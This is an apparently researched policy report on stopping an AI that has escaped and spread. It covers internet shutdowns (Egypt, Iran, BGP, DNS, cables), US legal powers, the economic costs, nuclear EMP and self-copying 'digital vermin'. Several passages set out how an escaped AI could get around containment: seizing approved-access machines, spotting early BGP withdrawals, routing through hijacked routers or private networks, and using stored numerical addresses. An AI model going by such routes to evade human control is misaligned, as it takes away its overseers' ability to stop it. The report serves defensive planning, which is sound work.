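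Egypt's 2011 shutdown was unusually thorough. During mass protests, the country's largest providers went offline in rapid succession from 12:34 a.m. on January 28, according to Converge Digest (2011). CircleID (2011) describes a huge spike in BGP withdrawals at that time, which made most Egyptian addresses unreachable. Noor, a smaller provider that served banks and the stock exchange, stayed up for a few more days. Some Egyptians got online by calling foreign internet providers over ordinary phone lines. The fiber cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt also appeared to keep working, because the providers had withdrawn routes without cutting cables, according to NFOrce's *Egypt leaves the internet (and returns)* (2011). Service returned just as quickly on February 2, after about five and a half days, when the major providers announced their routes again and major sites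 came back, according to a message to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2011).

Iran used a different method in 2026, also during protests. Almost all its foreign traffic passes through a gateway run by a state company. Madory's *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026) reports that traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC on January 8 and had nearly stopped by 18:45. But Iran left nearly all its ordinary routes in place and discarded the traffic when it arrived. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) points out that this let the state give access to chosen people and organizations, which it could not have done after withdrawing the routes.

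A second shutdown began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted almost three months. Traffic fell to well under 1% of earlier levels, according to Cloudflare (2026). When access began to return on May 26, traffic climbed within hours to 40% of the year's peak. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) tested every address block that Iran announced and concluded that the restoration was abrupt and centrally coordinated.

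Even this shutdown had several holes:

- **Approved users:** Officials and other favored users kept full access through special SIM cards. The amount of approved traffic grew steadily during the spring, as Madory (2026), in *Iran’s Internet Blackout*, showed.
- **Foreign routes:** An Iranian video company stayed partly reachable because five of its 15 address blocks ran through a foreign content-delivery network, which the gateway did not control.
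- **Satellites:** Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, kept working in January on terminals that people had smuggled in, although Iran jammed it in some cities. A United Nations radio board had urged Norway, which shares responsibility for Starlink's international registration with the United States, to have the service disabled in Iran, but the board can't enforce its decisions.

An escaped AI would need only one of these. For instance, it could break into the computer of someone with approved access. The January cut also gave some warning. Almost five hours earlier, Iran had begun withdrawing its newer IPv6 routes, which carry under 1% of its traffic. Anyone watching BGP announcements, including an AI, could have seen that.

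Cutting a country's foreign internet links is most useful if all the known copies are in that country, or if it has none and wants to keep them out. If copies are already running both inside and outside the country, each group can keep spreading where it is. Iran has a domestic network designed to keep local services running when foreign links are down. Such a network would let hospitals and banks keep working, but it would also give an AI more machines to reach.

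This would be much harder in the United States than it was in Iran or Egypt. Many companies carry the country's international traffic, through dozens of places where undersea cables come ashore and over land lines to Canada and Mexico, so there is no single gateway where officials could block it all.

### Withdrawing routes worldwide

Nobody has ever tried to shut down the global internet. Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues observed in *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (2017) that all national shutdowns up to then had been local and self-inflicted. Uganda and Iran also cut off only themselves in 2026. Vermeer's RAND study examines how a global shutdown might work through BGP, DNS or the physical links.

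The BGP version depends on Tier 1 networks, the large backbone companies that can reach every part of the internet without paying another network to carry their traffic. Vermeer expects that if they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. Some smaller networks that connect directly to one another would still work.

The Tier 1 networks would have to act together because traffic could still pass through any that kept running. There is no official list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based outside the United States. Those abroad include Arelion in Sweden, Tata Communications in India and NTT in Japan. If the US government could compel only the American networks, it might isolate the United States, but copies of the AI in other countries would still be connected to each other.

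One of these networks, CenturyLink's, failed on August 30, 2020. A customer had asked the company to block traffic from a single address, and staff mistakenly wrote the rule far too broadly. As the rule spread through CenturyLink's routers, it stopped them from maintaining their BGP connections. The failure began shortly after 10:00 UTC, and estimates of how long it took to clear completely range from four and a half to five and a half hours.

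*August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020) reports that global traffic fell by only 3.5% during the CenturyLink outage, and that nearly all of the drop came from CenturyLink's own internet customers in the United States. Prince's company, Cloudflare, also buys connections from other large networks, and its systems began moving traffic to them within seconds. In eight minutes they had stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities where the two companies connect. Software at many other companies does the same, and it would reroute an AI's traffic along with everyone else's.

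The outage was worst for customers who had no other provider or could not get CenturyLink to stop announcing their routes. Medina and Kesavan, in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, found that the company kept announcing routes after its customers had withdrawn them, so it kept receiving their traffic and dropping it. Vermeer notes that networks could do this on purpose to prolong a shutdown. This would make rerouting harder, but other networks could respond by disconnecting from them. NTT disconnected from CenturyLink about three hours into the outage, and Telia (now Arelion) did so an hour later at CenturyLink's request, which probably helped CenturyLink recover. Ullrich (2020), in *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems*, quotes the company's update that connections were coming back after a configuration change, though some customers might have to reset theirs manually.

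Vermeer sets out three assumptions behind a BGP shutdown:

- The US government could take control of all, or nearly all, of the Tier 1 networks at the same time.
- The AI could not set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks.
- The networks could stop routing soon after the government took control.

The first assumption is the least plausible for a country acting alone, and the CenturyLink outage suggests that missing even a few networks would leave much of the traffic moving. Vermeer has the most doubts about the second, because a highly capable AI might easily build new routes through systems it controlled. This would be difficult for today's agents, because a copy on a hijacked office server would first have to take over routers, or machines connected to two networks, that still had working links. But nobody would consider a global shutdown unless the AI was much more capable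 than that. The third assumption might hold if every company's engineers cooperated. But if they thought the withdrawals were an accident or an attack, they would try to reverse them, and some of their software would do so automatically.

Vermeer also considers revoking the digital certificates that networks can use to check BGP announcements. Five regional registries are at the top of the certificate system, so this would require the cooperation of fewer organizations. But revocation would affect only networks that enforce the checks, and few use the strictest form. In a small 2022 survey, only 15% of respondents had reviewed or tested an early version.

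### Shutting down the domain name system

To look up a name such as example.com, a DNS server may first query a root server to find the servers for names ending in .com. The .com servers direct it to the servers for example.com, which give the numerical address. Twelve organizations run the 13 official root servers, each of which is a group of machines, with nearly 2,000 machines in total around the world. Nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States, including NASA and two parts of the military. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore thinks DNS may be more practical to shut down than BGP.

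Closing nine of the 12 root server operators would cause less than three-quarters of the disruption of closing them all, because all the root servers give the same answers, and a DNS server that gets no reply from one tries another. In October 2002, an attack badly disrupted nine of the 13 root servers for about an hour, and most internet users noticed nothing. The US government would also need the three foreign operators to close, and all 12 would have to switch off their machines in other countries. Many of those machines are in buildings that local companies run.

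If they succeeded, most names would still work for a while, because other DNS servers store the answers they get. Rothenberger and colleagues found that important records from the root stay valid for 24 to 48 hours. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. An AI whose number of copies doubled every 12 hours would have four times as many by then. Some network administrators also keep a copy of the whole root file, which is public and small, and could keep using it for much longer.

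Numerical addresses still work after domain names stop working. A person who wants to read the news doesn't know the newspaper's numerical address, but a program could have saved a list of the addresses of its other copies before the shutdown. Malware that contacts its operators through fixed numerical addresses has been common for decades. Facebook's outage doesn't show whether software can manage without DNS, because many of the company's numerical addresses had become unreachable too.

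Of the assumptions Vermeer lists for DNS, the weakest is that the AI needs domain names to spread. A DNS shutdown would disrupt people much more than it would disrupt the AI. Blocking a few particular names is more promising if an AI relies on them, as the Conficker worm did.

### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

A physical cut would work whatever addresses or routes the AI used. The obvious places to cut are internet exchange points, which are buildings where many networks exchange traffic, and the landing points of undersea cables. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 exchange points with at least two networks, and more than 600 undersea cables that were active or planned in early 2025. Undersea cables reportedly carry over 99% of traffic between continents.

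Traffic is much more concentrated than these numbers suggest. A few exchanges in places such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, handle a disproportionate share. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. According to a 2016 estimate, 50 to 70% of all traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn, but the estimate is old and hard to check.

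The share of traffic disrupted is a poor measure of success against an AI, though, because most traffic is video, and losing it would not matter to an AI that needs to send only a few kilobytes of instructions. The remaining slow links would seriously hinder only the copying of large models (see the table at the start of this section). That would still help, because each transfer of a one-terabyte model by satellite would take days.

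Cutting almost all internet connections would require thousands of people to disconnect cables at hundreds of sites, with the agreement of nearly every country. Vermeer judges this infeasible without rebuilding parts of the internet for the purpose. Destroying the equipment would require less cooperation from people at the sites but would make recovery much slower. A ship usually needs days or weeks to repair one undersea cable, and there are too few ships to repair hundreds of cables at once.

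Some links would also survive the closure of every exchange. Satellites would still connect scattered users, and networks inside each country would keep their direct connections to each other. Large technology companies have private fiber, including their own undersea cables, that bypasses the public exchanges. These private networks may be the most valuable part of the internet to an escaped AI, because they connect the data centers that hold most of the world's AI chips.

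The companies that own those networks can shut them down themselves. Facebook once disconnected its data centers by accident with a single command, and SpaceX could turn off Starlink. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle each disconnected their AI data centers from the internet and from one another, they would keep an AI on those machines from spreading and protect uninfected machines from copies outside. This would require far fewer people to act than any of Vermeer's global schemes, and much of the public internet would keep running, although services hosted in those data centers would fail. The companies would need to keep AI sites on a separate part of the network from hospital records or payment systems, which few have had a reason to do.

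### Removing the copies without a network

All three global approaches could at best contain an escaped AI, because they don't delete its weights or turn off its chips. Vermeer points out that people would have to organize its eradication without the internet.

Cutting internet connections would take away most of the methods that have worked against malware. The update that removed Emotet, for example, could not have reached computers that were offline. Security companies share descriptions of new malware through email and online databases. Cloud companies manage their servers remotely, often from another country. Investigators find infected machines by watching their traffic or scanning them from outside. Without a network, someone would have to visit each site with clean software on a drive, and most small businesses have nobody who could do it.

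Responders might not be able to rely on phones during an internet shutdown, since many phone networks use the same cables and equipment as the internet. They would need radios, satellite phones or a separate government network, all tested in advance. Ideally they would block everybody's traffic except their own. Iran's system of approved users is the closest working example, though Iran built it to silence its citizens and it depends on a central gateway. Any approved machine would also be a target for the AI.

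Officials could also misjudge whether the cut was working. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that internet scans showed the number of visible machines in Iran rising sevenfold during the second shutdown, although almost none had become reachable. Equipment at the gateway was sending fake replies for machines that did not exist. For the same reason, scans after access returned showed 3.6 times as many machines as before the shutdowns. BGP data was also misleading, because 80 to 88% of Iran's address blocks remained in the world's routing tables while the traffic had stopped. Researchers had to compare several kinds of measurement, made over the internet, to work out what was happening.

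Reconnecting is risky too. Suppose 20 countries isolate themselves, and each has a 90% chance of removing every copy of the AI before they reconnect. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.9^20, or about 12%. One failure would be enough to let the AI spread again. Countries could reconnect a few at a time and watch for signs of the AI, but this would keep them offline longer.

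A shutdown can still be worthwhile if it gives people time to take other measures. While the AI can't reach new machines, they can cut power to the sites where they know it is running, fix the security flaws it has been using and cancel stolen credentials. This works best when the AI has spread to only a few places and people know where they are, but a global shutdown would be excessive in that case.

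### What a US president could order

An American president who wanted to cut internet connections would probably rely on Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which has separate rules for radio and wire communications.

The president can close radio stations or have the government take them over if national security or defense requires it. The president must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality. The definition of radio is broad enough to cover mobile phone towers and satellite ground stations. An escaped AI that was attacking infrastructure could plausibly count as a national emergency.

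The president can close or take over any facility for wire communication, but only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". These facilities probably include the fiber and exchanges that carry most internet traffic. The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress stops it earlier. If the government takes over facilities, it must compensate their owners.

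It is doubtful that an escaped AI would qualify as a threat of war. The argument that it does would be fairly strong if a foreign government had released the AI or if the AI was attacking American forces. It would be weak if the AI had escaped from an American company and was only copying itself. Congress last rewrote this part of the law in 1942, soon after Pearl Harbor, with telephones and telegraphs in mind. A court might decide that the law doesn't cover a modern data center, or that cutting off communications for most of the country violates the First Amendment. But a shutdown could be over before a court ruled.

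No president has used Section 706 to shut down the internet, and Congress has never settled whether a president could. In 2011, after Egypt shut down its internet, the sponsors of a cybersecurity bill added a statement that the president had no authority to do the same, but the bill did not pass. In 2020, Senator Rand Paul joined two Democratic senators in proposing a bill to remove much of the power granted by Section 706, but it also failed.

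The federal government also has narrower powers. It can revoke the license of an undersea cable that lands in the United States, but only after notice and a hearing. The Department of Homeland Security has a procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for coordinating local shutdowns of mobile phone service, for example if someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. It was designed for places like a tunnel or a city district. It includes steps for checking that a request is genuine and for restoring service afterwards, which a procedure for disconnecting data centers would also need.

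None of these powers apply to a Swedish backbone company or a root server operator in Japan. Even domestically, an order to close a wire facility would not specify which connections engineers should cut first or which ones responders needed to keep. As with electricity, a law written for this purpose would be better. It could let officials order specific data centers and networks to be isolated on evidence that an escaped AI was running there, with a short time limit and quick court review.

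## What an internet shutdown would cost

Nobody has measured the cost of a global internet shutdown, because there has never been one. The evidence comes from national shutdowns, most of which governments ordered to control protests, news or exam cheating. Estimates of what those shutdowns cost come mostly from formulas, and different formulas produce very different results.

### How the estimates work

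The simplest method multiplies three numbers:

loss = output per day × share of output that stops × number of days

*Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a Brookings paper (West, 2016), assumes that a shutdown directly removes the digital economy's share of a country's output, then adds 1.54 times that loss to cover other businesses. By this method, a week without the internet in the United States, where the digital economy was about 6% of output, would cost about $21 billion directly and $54.1 billion in total. The multiplier probably exaggerates the damage from a short shutdown, because it comes from an estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 other jobs, and most people in those other jobs would still be at work a week later.

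NetBlocks, a group that monitors outages, offers an online calculator called the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*. It builds on West's method and another designed for sub-Saharan Africa. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates".

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a report commissioned by Facebook, based its estimates on studies of how much broadband use adds to economic growth. It estimated that a complete shutdown would cost a highly connected country about 1.9% of each day's output, a moderately connected country 1%, and a poorly connected country 0.4%. Deloitte thought these figures might be too high for very short shutdowns and expected much larger effects from long ones.

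The Internet Society (2025) uses a statistical model of what happened to economies that had shutdowns. Governments often cut the internet during unrest, which itself hurts the economy, so the model is meant to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the unrest. In its worked example, ten days offline would have cost India about $83 million in 2021. West's formula, with the same output figure and West's 5.6% digital share for India, gives about $40 billion, nearly 500 times as much.

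The true figure is probably between the two. West's formula assumes that all online business disappears and that other business is lost as a result. The Internet Society multiplies its result by 35%, the assumed share of that year's shutdowns that affected a whole country or region instead of a single service. This reduction seems unjustified for a shutdown already known to be total, but removing it would raise the estimate only to $237 million.

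All these methods leave out a lot. West did not count lost taxes, lower worker productivity or damage to business confidence. The digital share leaves out most of the output of a supermarket that sells food in person but orders its stock online. The formulas can also overstate losses, because they count a purchase as lost even if the customer makes it a week later. When NetBlocks launched its tool, an Internet Society director acknowledged that nobody could quantify the harm to people.

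### What national shutdowns have cost

The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost about $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The estimate covered revenue lost from blocked phone and internet services, which made up 3–4% of the economy. CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services* notes that it excluded losses in online shopping, tourism and call centers.

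Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* used the NetBlocks tool to estimate that shutdowns cost $19.7 billion worldwide that year, including $11.9 billion in Russia. It counted 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries. Top10VPN covers VPNs, which people use to get around blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Nearly half of the hours of disruption in the report were social media blocks, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of losing the whole internet.

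Iran's second shutdown of 2026, a more useful example, lasted 2,093 hours, or about 87 days, according to Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*. NetBlocks put the losses at $1.8 billion after 48 days, according to Iran International's *Iran halts petrochemical exports to supply domestic market*. After 70 days, its estimate was more than $2.6 billion, according to Motevalli's *Iranian businesses buckle under strain of record internet shutdown*. Both figures work out to about $37 million a day, and at that rate the whole shutdown cost a little over $3.2 billion. But because the estimate adds the same amount every day, it can't show whether the damage was getting worse.

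ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a similar calculation by the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, which multiplied Iran's daily output of $1,016 million by a digital share of 4% to get $40.6 million a day. The close match with NetBlocks's estimate is weak confirmation, since both methods depend on the size of the digital economy. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, quoted in RFE/RL's *Back Online, Iranians Face The Same Internet Restrictions*, also put direct losses at up to $40 million a day, and indirect losses at up to $80 million more. Together, these losses could reach about 12% of Iran's daily output.

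Nobody can cleanly separate these losses from those of the war. The owner of a Tehran clothing business told Motevalli that the main cause of the recession was "the digital siege, not the bombs", but the company's website had also gone down for several days after airstrikes damaged a data center.

### A global shutdown

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 projected world output of $126.3 trillion for the year at market exchange rates, or about $346 billion a day. The table shows the loss if 5%, 20% or 50% of activity stopped. These shares and the descriptions of what might have stopped are assumptions.

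| Share of activity that stops | What might have stopped | Loss per day | Loss per week at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Roughly the digital economy | $17 billion | $121 billion |
| 20% | Also much office work, foreign trade and card payments | $69 billion | $484 billion |
| 50% | Also many deliveries and factories, and some power supplies | $173 billion | $1.2 trillion |

Even at 5%, a single day would cost nearly as much as Top10VPN estimates all government-imposed internet shutdowns cost in 2025. The 5% figure is probably too low after the first day or two, because people in a national shutdown can still get help, goods and money from countries that are online, while a global shutdown would hit every country at once.

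The loss per day would also probably rise as inventories, cash and fuel ran out. Deloitte cites a study that estimated the loss from a ten-day internet outage affecting auto-parts makers in the American Midwest at more than $65 million, with greater daily losses toward the end. Shortages can also spread from one factory to another. Deloitte reports that when two General Motors parts plants had to stop work, more than 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants shut down.

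The oil shortage of 2026 is a useful comparison. In Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), the IMF's deputy research director said that countries had softened the shortage by drawing down reserves and finding substitutes, but that these measures were losing their effect. Companies also have reserves for an internet shutdown, such as goods in a warehouse or cash in a safe, but these would last only days or weeks.

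Suppose 5% of economic activity stops on the first day, and the share rises by three percentage points each day. The first week would then cost about $340 billion and the second about $850 billion. The total of $1.2 trillion is nearly five times what it would be if the loss stayed at 5%. The rise would slow as people found ways to work offline, and some postponed purchases would take place later, but a formula that assumes a fixed daily loss could still be badly wrong.

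### Who would be hurt first

Most card payments and cash withdrawals would fail within minutes, because most card terminals and cash machines contact a bank before approving a transaction. On July 8, 2022, a faulty update at Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, cut off more than 12 million customers, and debit payments failed across the country. Some terminals can approve purchases offline, but the shop or bank then risks not getting paid. People could still pay in cash, but most could use only what they already had.

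Emergency calls and the phone networks that carry them could fail almost as quickly. Some Rogers customers could not reach 911 during the outage. In November 2023, a failure at the Australian company Optus left 2,145 people unable to reach emergency services. Phones can often use another company's network for such calls, but in a global shutdown that network might be down too.

Hospitals could keep treating patients, but they would lose access to records and test results stored elsewhere and might be unable to reach staff at home. When Pakistan cut mobile service within 5 kilometers of a parade in March 2015, the shutdown affected a major hospital and an airport, according to West. The WannaCry computer worm disrupted about 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts in May 2017 and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. More than half of the disrupted trusts had no infection,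 but some of these had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, which is closer to what an emergency disconnection would do.

Food would become harder to buy over several days. Supermarkets keep little stock and rely on computers to order more and plan deliveries. They may also have to close while their shelves are still full. In July 2021, an attack through a software supplier disabled the checkouts at Coop, a Swedish grocery chain, which closed most of its roughly 800 stores. In Iran, one resident told Iran International that at least half of the shops had closed, though the war was partly responsible.

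The effects on power and water are the hardest to predict. Utilities often control their equipment over private networks, and many plants can run on local controls. In February 2022, a cyberattack on a satellite network cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, but they kept generating electricity. An internet shutdown therefore wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout. The danger would grow as operators lost weather forecasts, struggled to contact repair crews and waited for parts or water-treatment chemicals. If the power did fail, many phone towers would stop working within hours as their batteries ran down.

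A long shutdown would also take away people's incomes. Ynetnews cites estimates that around 5 million jobs in Iran depend on internet access. Iran's vice president for women's affairs warned that women were hit hardest because they run most of the small businesses that sell online, Motevalli reports. Tehran residents at times paid roughly 100 times the normal price for the access that remained, about $7.50 per gigabyte, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown but still face heavy* (2026).

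### What would lower the bill

The biggest saving would come from disconnecting a smaller area. If a region that produced a tenth of the world's output went offline and 20% of its activity stopped, the direct loss would be about $7 billion a day, instead of $69 billion for the whole world. Companies elsewhere would lose some supplies and customers, but they could find others. Jordan targeted a much smaller area in 2025 to stop exam cheating. It restricted messaging apps at a few cell towers near exam centers, for at most 90 minutes at a time. The disruption was too small for Top10VPN to include in its total.

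Slowing the internet is cheaper than cutting it off, but it doesn't work well against an escaped AI. Deloitte estimated that halving connection speeds would cost only 0.15% of daily output. But halving speeds would only double the time the AI needed to copy its weights, from 16 minutes to 32 for the 119 GB model in the earlier example. A limit severe enough to delay the AI for days would cost nearly as much as a full shutdown.

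Russia's restrictions in 2025 show that limiting internet speeds could be costly without stopping an escaped AI. Russian networks let through only about the first 16 kilobytes from many Western websites, which made most of those sites unusable. Top10VPN puts the cost at $3.73 billion, which it calls a rough approximation. But 16 kilobytes can hold more than 2,000 words of plain text, so copies of an AI could have kept coordinating.

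Keeping essential traffic running would save more lives than any other measure here. Iran's domestic network, for example, kept banking and local messaging available. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* describes this network as a way to reduce the economic damage. The network did not replace the internet, however, because many businesses relied on foreign apps such as Instagram for sales.

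Iran also chose many of its exceptions badly. Favored users kept full access, and RFE/RL reports that wealthier people could buy a service called Internet Pro. *The price of access* concludes that such arrangements make access more unequal. In an AI emergency, officials should choose exceptions based on what a connection is used for, starting with ambulance dispatch, hospitals, payments and power control. They should also keep the list short so that the AI has fewer connections to exploit.

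Offline fallbacks would reduce the harm on both sides of a cut. Shops could accept limited card payments offline, hospitals could keep recent copies of patient records on site, and utilities could train staff to run equipment by hand. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers after a cyberattack in 2017. Its chairman said volumes fell by only about 20% during the ten days the rebuild took, because employees did much of the work by hand. But Maersk's customers and suppliers could still use the internet, so a global shutdown would be much harder to work around.

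Restoring connections does not immediately bring back traffic or customers. On May 26, NetBlocks measured Iran's connectivity at 34% of normal in the afternoon and 86% by evening. The next day, traffic was still about 40% of its earlier level, according to the Los Angeles Times. Slow connections and continuing blocks were partly responsible. Some customers had also left, and a video creator in Isfahan had lost much of an audience built up over years.

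Companies and governments can practice restarting in a planned order, with essential services first, and check that their backups work without an internet connection. In the example of rising losses, restoring everything after ten days instead of fourteen would save about $550 billion, nearly half the two-week cost.

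## Nuclear electromagnetic pulses and AI built to remove the escaped AI

Cutting power or internet connections around the world would require many companies and governments to cooperate. Vermeer's RAND study also looks at two measures the United States might be able to take alone. One is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics, and the other is to release AI built to fight the escaped one. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer wanted to check these "wild options" because people suggest them without considering how well they would work.

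The study covers only scenarios in which an AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe for humanity and the US government. No AI system known in 2026 comes close to this.

### What a nuclear pulse does

A nuclear explosion high in or above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics and power grids. The Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022) explains the pulse's three parts. The peak strengths in the table are from Horton's *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019).

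| Part | When it occurs | Peak strength at the worst place on the ground | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (fast) | Within about a millionth of a second | 50,000 volts per meter | Electronics, especially those attached to cables |
| E2 (intermediate) | Up to a tenth of a second | 100 volts per meter | Little, since it resembles lightning and grids already have lightning protection |
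| E3 (slow) | Over the next minute or more | Tens of volts per kilometer | Long power lines and the large transformers connected to them |

E1 begins when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons off air molecules about 30 km above the ground. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit a very strong radio pulse. E3 comes from the explosion's hot, electrically charged debris, which distorts the Earth's magnetic field.

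An E1 field of 50,000 volts per meter induces 500 volts in a 1 cm wire, enough to destroy many small components. E3 is far too weak to do this, but the voltage it induces grows with the length of the line. At 35 volts per kilometer, a 200 km power line would pick up 7,000 volts, and the resulting current could overheat transformers or make the grid's voltage collapse.

Vermeer considers using E1 to destroy the computers an AI runs on, and treats E3 mainly as collateral damage. But buildings weaken E1. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field to a tenth, so the same 1 cm wire would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry block less, but still a lot. Surge protectors can divert voltage from cables, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, which also helps against E1. Large data centers tend to have few windows and plenty of surge protection,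 so they are among the harder targets.

### How many explosions it would take

One explosion can produce an E1 pulse over more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Detonating the weapon at a higher altitude would spread a weaker pulse over a larger area.

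The Earth has about 150 million km² of land. Covering 10% of it with strong fields would therefore take

(0.10 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Covering the contiguous United States alone with electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions. They would have to be staggered, because each explosion ionizes the atmosphere, which would weaken the next pulse until the atmosphere recovered. Nobody knows how long that takes, and an AI could use the time to copy itself to places that had not been hit.

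Ten percent would not quite cover the contiguous United States and China together, and would leave every computer in Europe, India and Japan untouched. Aiming only at areas with many computers could still miss hundreds of copies, since the earlier examples showed that this many could run on a few racks in ordinary office buildings that nobody has listed.

### Four assumptions that all have to hold

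Vermeer argues that a HEMP attack would make sense only if:

- the pulse damaged or disrupted enough of the equipment the AI needs;
- the United States had enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them;
- the attack hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back;
- other nuclear powers did not respond with a massive nuclear attack.

The supply of weapons is probably the smallest problem. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, so 150 would be about 4% of them, although it designed them for other purposes. Vermeer assumes that the United States has or could get enough weapons for a limited list of targets, such as one country's data centers. But officials with such a list can cut the power to those buildings instead.

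The assumption about retaliation is much harder to accept. The missiles would be heading for other countries' territory, and Vermeer points out that they would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Governments with nuclear weapons would have minutes to decide whether to believe an American explanation. Warning them beforehand would reduce the danger, but then the United States could no longer launch the attack alone and at short notice.

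The assumptions also conflict with one another. Using more weapons would make the AI more likely to lose its computers, but it would also do more harm to people and give other countries more reason to retaliate. Vermeer concludes that all four assumptions are extremely unlikely to hold at once, especially if the attack has to be global.

### What tests and studies show about the damage

The most famous real example is Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test about 400 km above the Pacific in July 1962. In Honolulu, more than 1,400 km away, about 30 strings of streetlights went out, around 1% of the city's lights. Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, concluded that the electromagnetic pulse was responsible. It had blown small protective fuses, and a worker could repair each string in about five minutes.

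The damage in Honolulu was mild, but the pulse there was weak. Vittitoe puts its peak at 5,600 volts per meter, about a ninth of the standard worst case, and calculates that the voltage in the wiring was barely enough to blow the fuses. A stronger pulse could have put out many more lights. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan later that year reportedly disabled a telephone line 570 km long and started a fire at a power plant. Neither country's tests are a good guide to how modern computers would fare, since these use far more delicate components but often have better protection.

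Starfish Prime did more harm in space, where it damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit (Boatman, 2022, *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*). Thousands of satellites are in orbit now, and responders might rely on some of them to communicate if the internet were down.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked with more than 60 utilities on the most detailed public study of how a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would affect the American grid. EPRI (2019) found that the fast pulse (E1) and the slow pulse together could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide one, with little damage to large transformers. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that E1 could disrupt or damage about 5% of the digital relays that protect transmission lines, or about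 15% if the pulse was severe.

EPRI's laboratory tests support Vermeer's point about buildings. Relays survived direct exposure better than expected, and an all-metal control building protected them adequately. Cables were a bigger problem than expected, because they picked up higher voltages in the simulations and the equipment failed at lower voltages. A data center has many cables, so its walls alone would not determine whether its equipment survives.

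Critics thought EPRI's study was too reassuring. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the grid would not get effective protection if the government relied on the study. A commission set up by Congress had gone further, calling HEMP an existential threat to the United States. Both sides have reasons to favor their conclusions, since utilities would have to pay for expensive protection and the commission's job was to assess the threat.

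EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities first installed protection against E1. As of 2022, no federal rule required them to, according to the Congressional Research Service. EPRI's study covered only the transmission system, leaving out power plants, local lines and customers' equipment, including that in data centers.

Newer research has not settled the question. May, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids*, ran 700 simulations on an artificial grid because the real effects are so uncertain. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), which describes part of a model that American national laboratories are building, still calls the US grid's vulnerability "not well known". *Study Probes Risks to Power Plants from Electromagnetic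 Pulse*, in Magnetics Magazine, reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee have been testing inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid and are vulnerable to the pulse. Backup power systems in data centers also contain inverters, so a pulse might stop some computers without damaging any AI chips.

On either view of the damage, HEMP looks like a poor option for stopping an AI, even in the extreme emergency that Vermeer has in mind. If EPRI is right, many data centers would keep running on their generators during a regional blackout. If the commission was right, the attack might stop the AI but would also leave hundreds of millions of people without electricity, and probably without clean water soon after. The best-protected computers would be the most likely to survive, and they include many of those most useful to an AI.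 Copies of the weights on disconnected drives might also survive.

### Filling up the AI's computers

The other measures are less destructive. "Digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations. They would leave the escaped AI with less computing power without having to find or understand it. Criminals already do something similar when they secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

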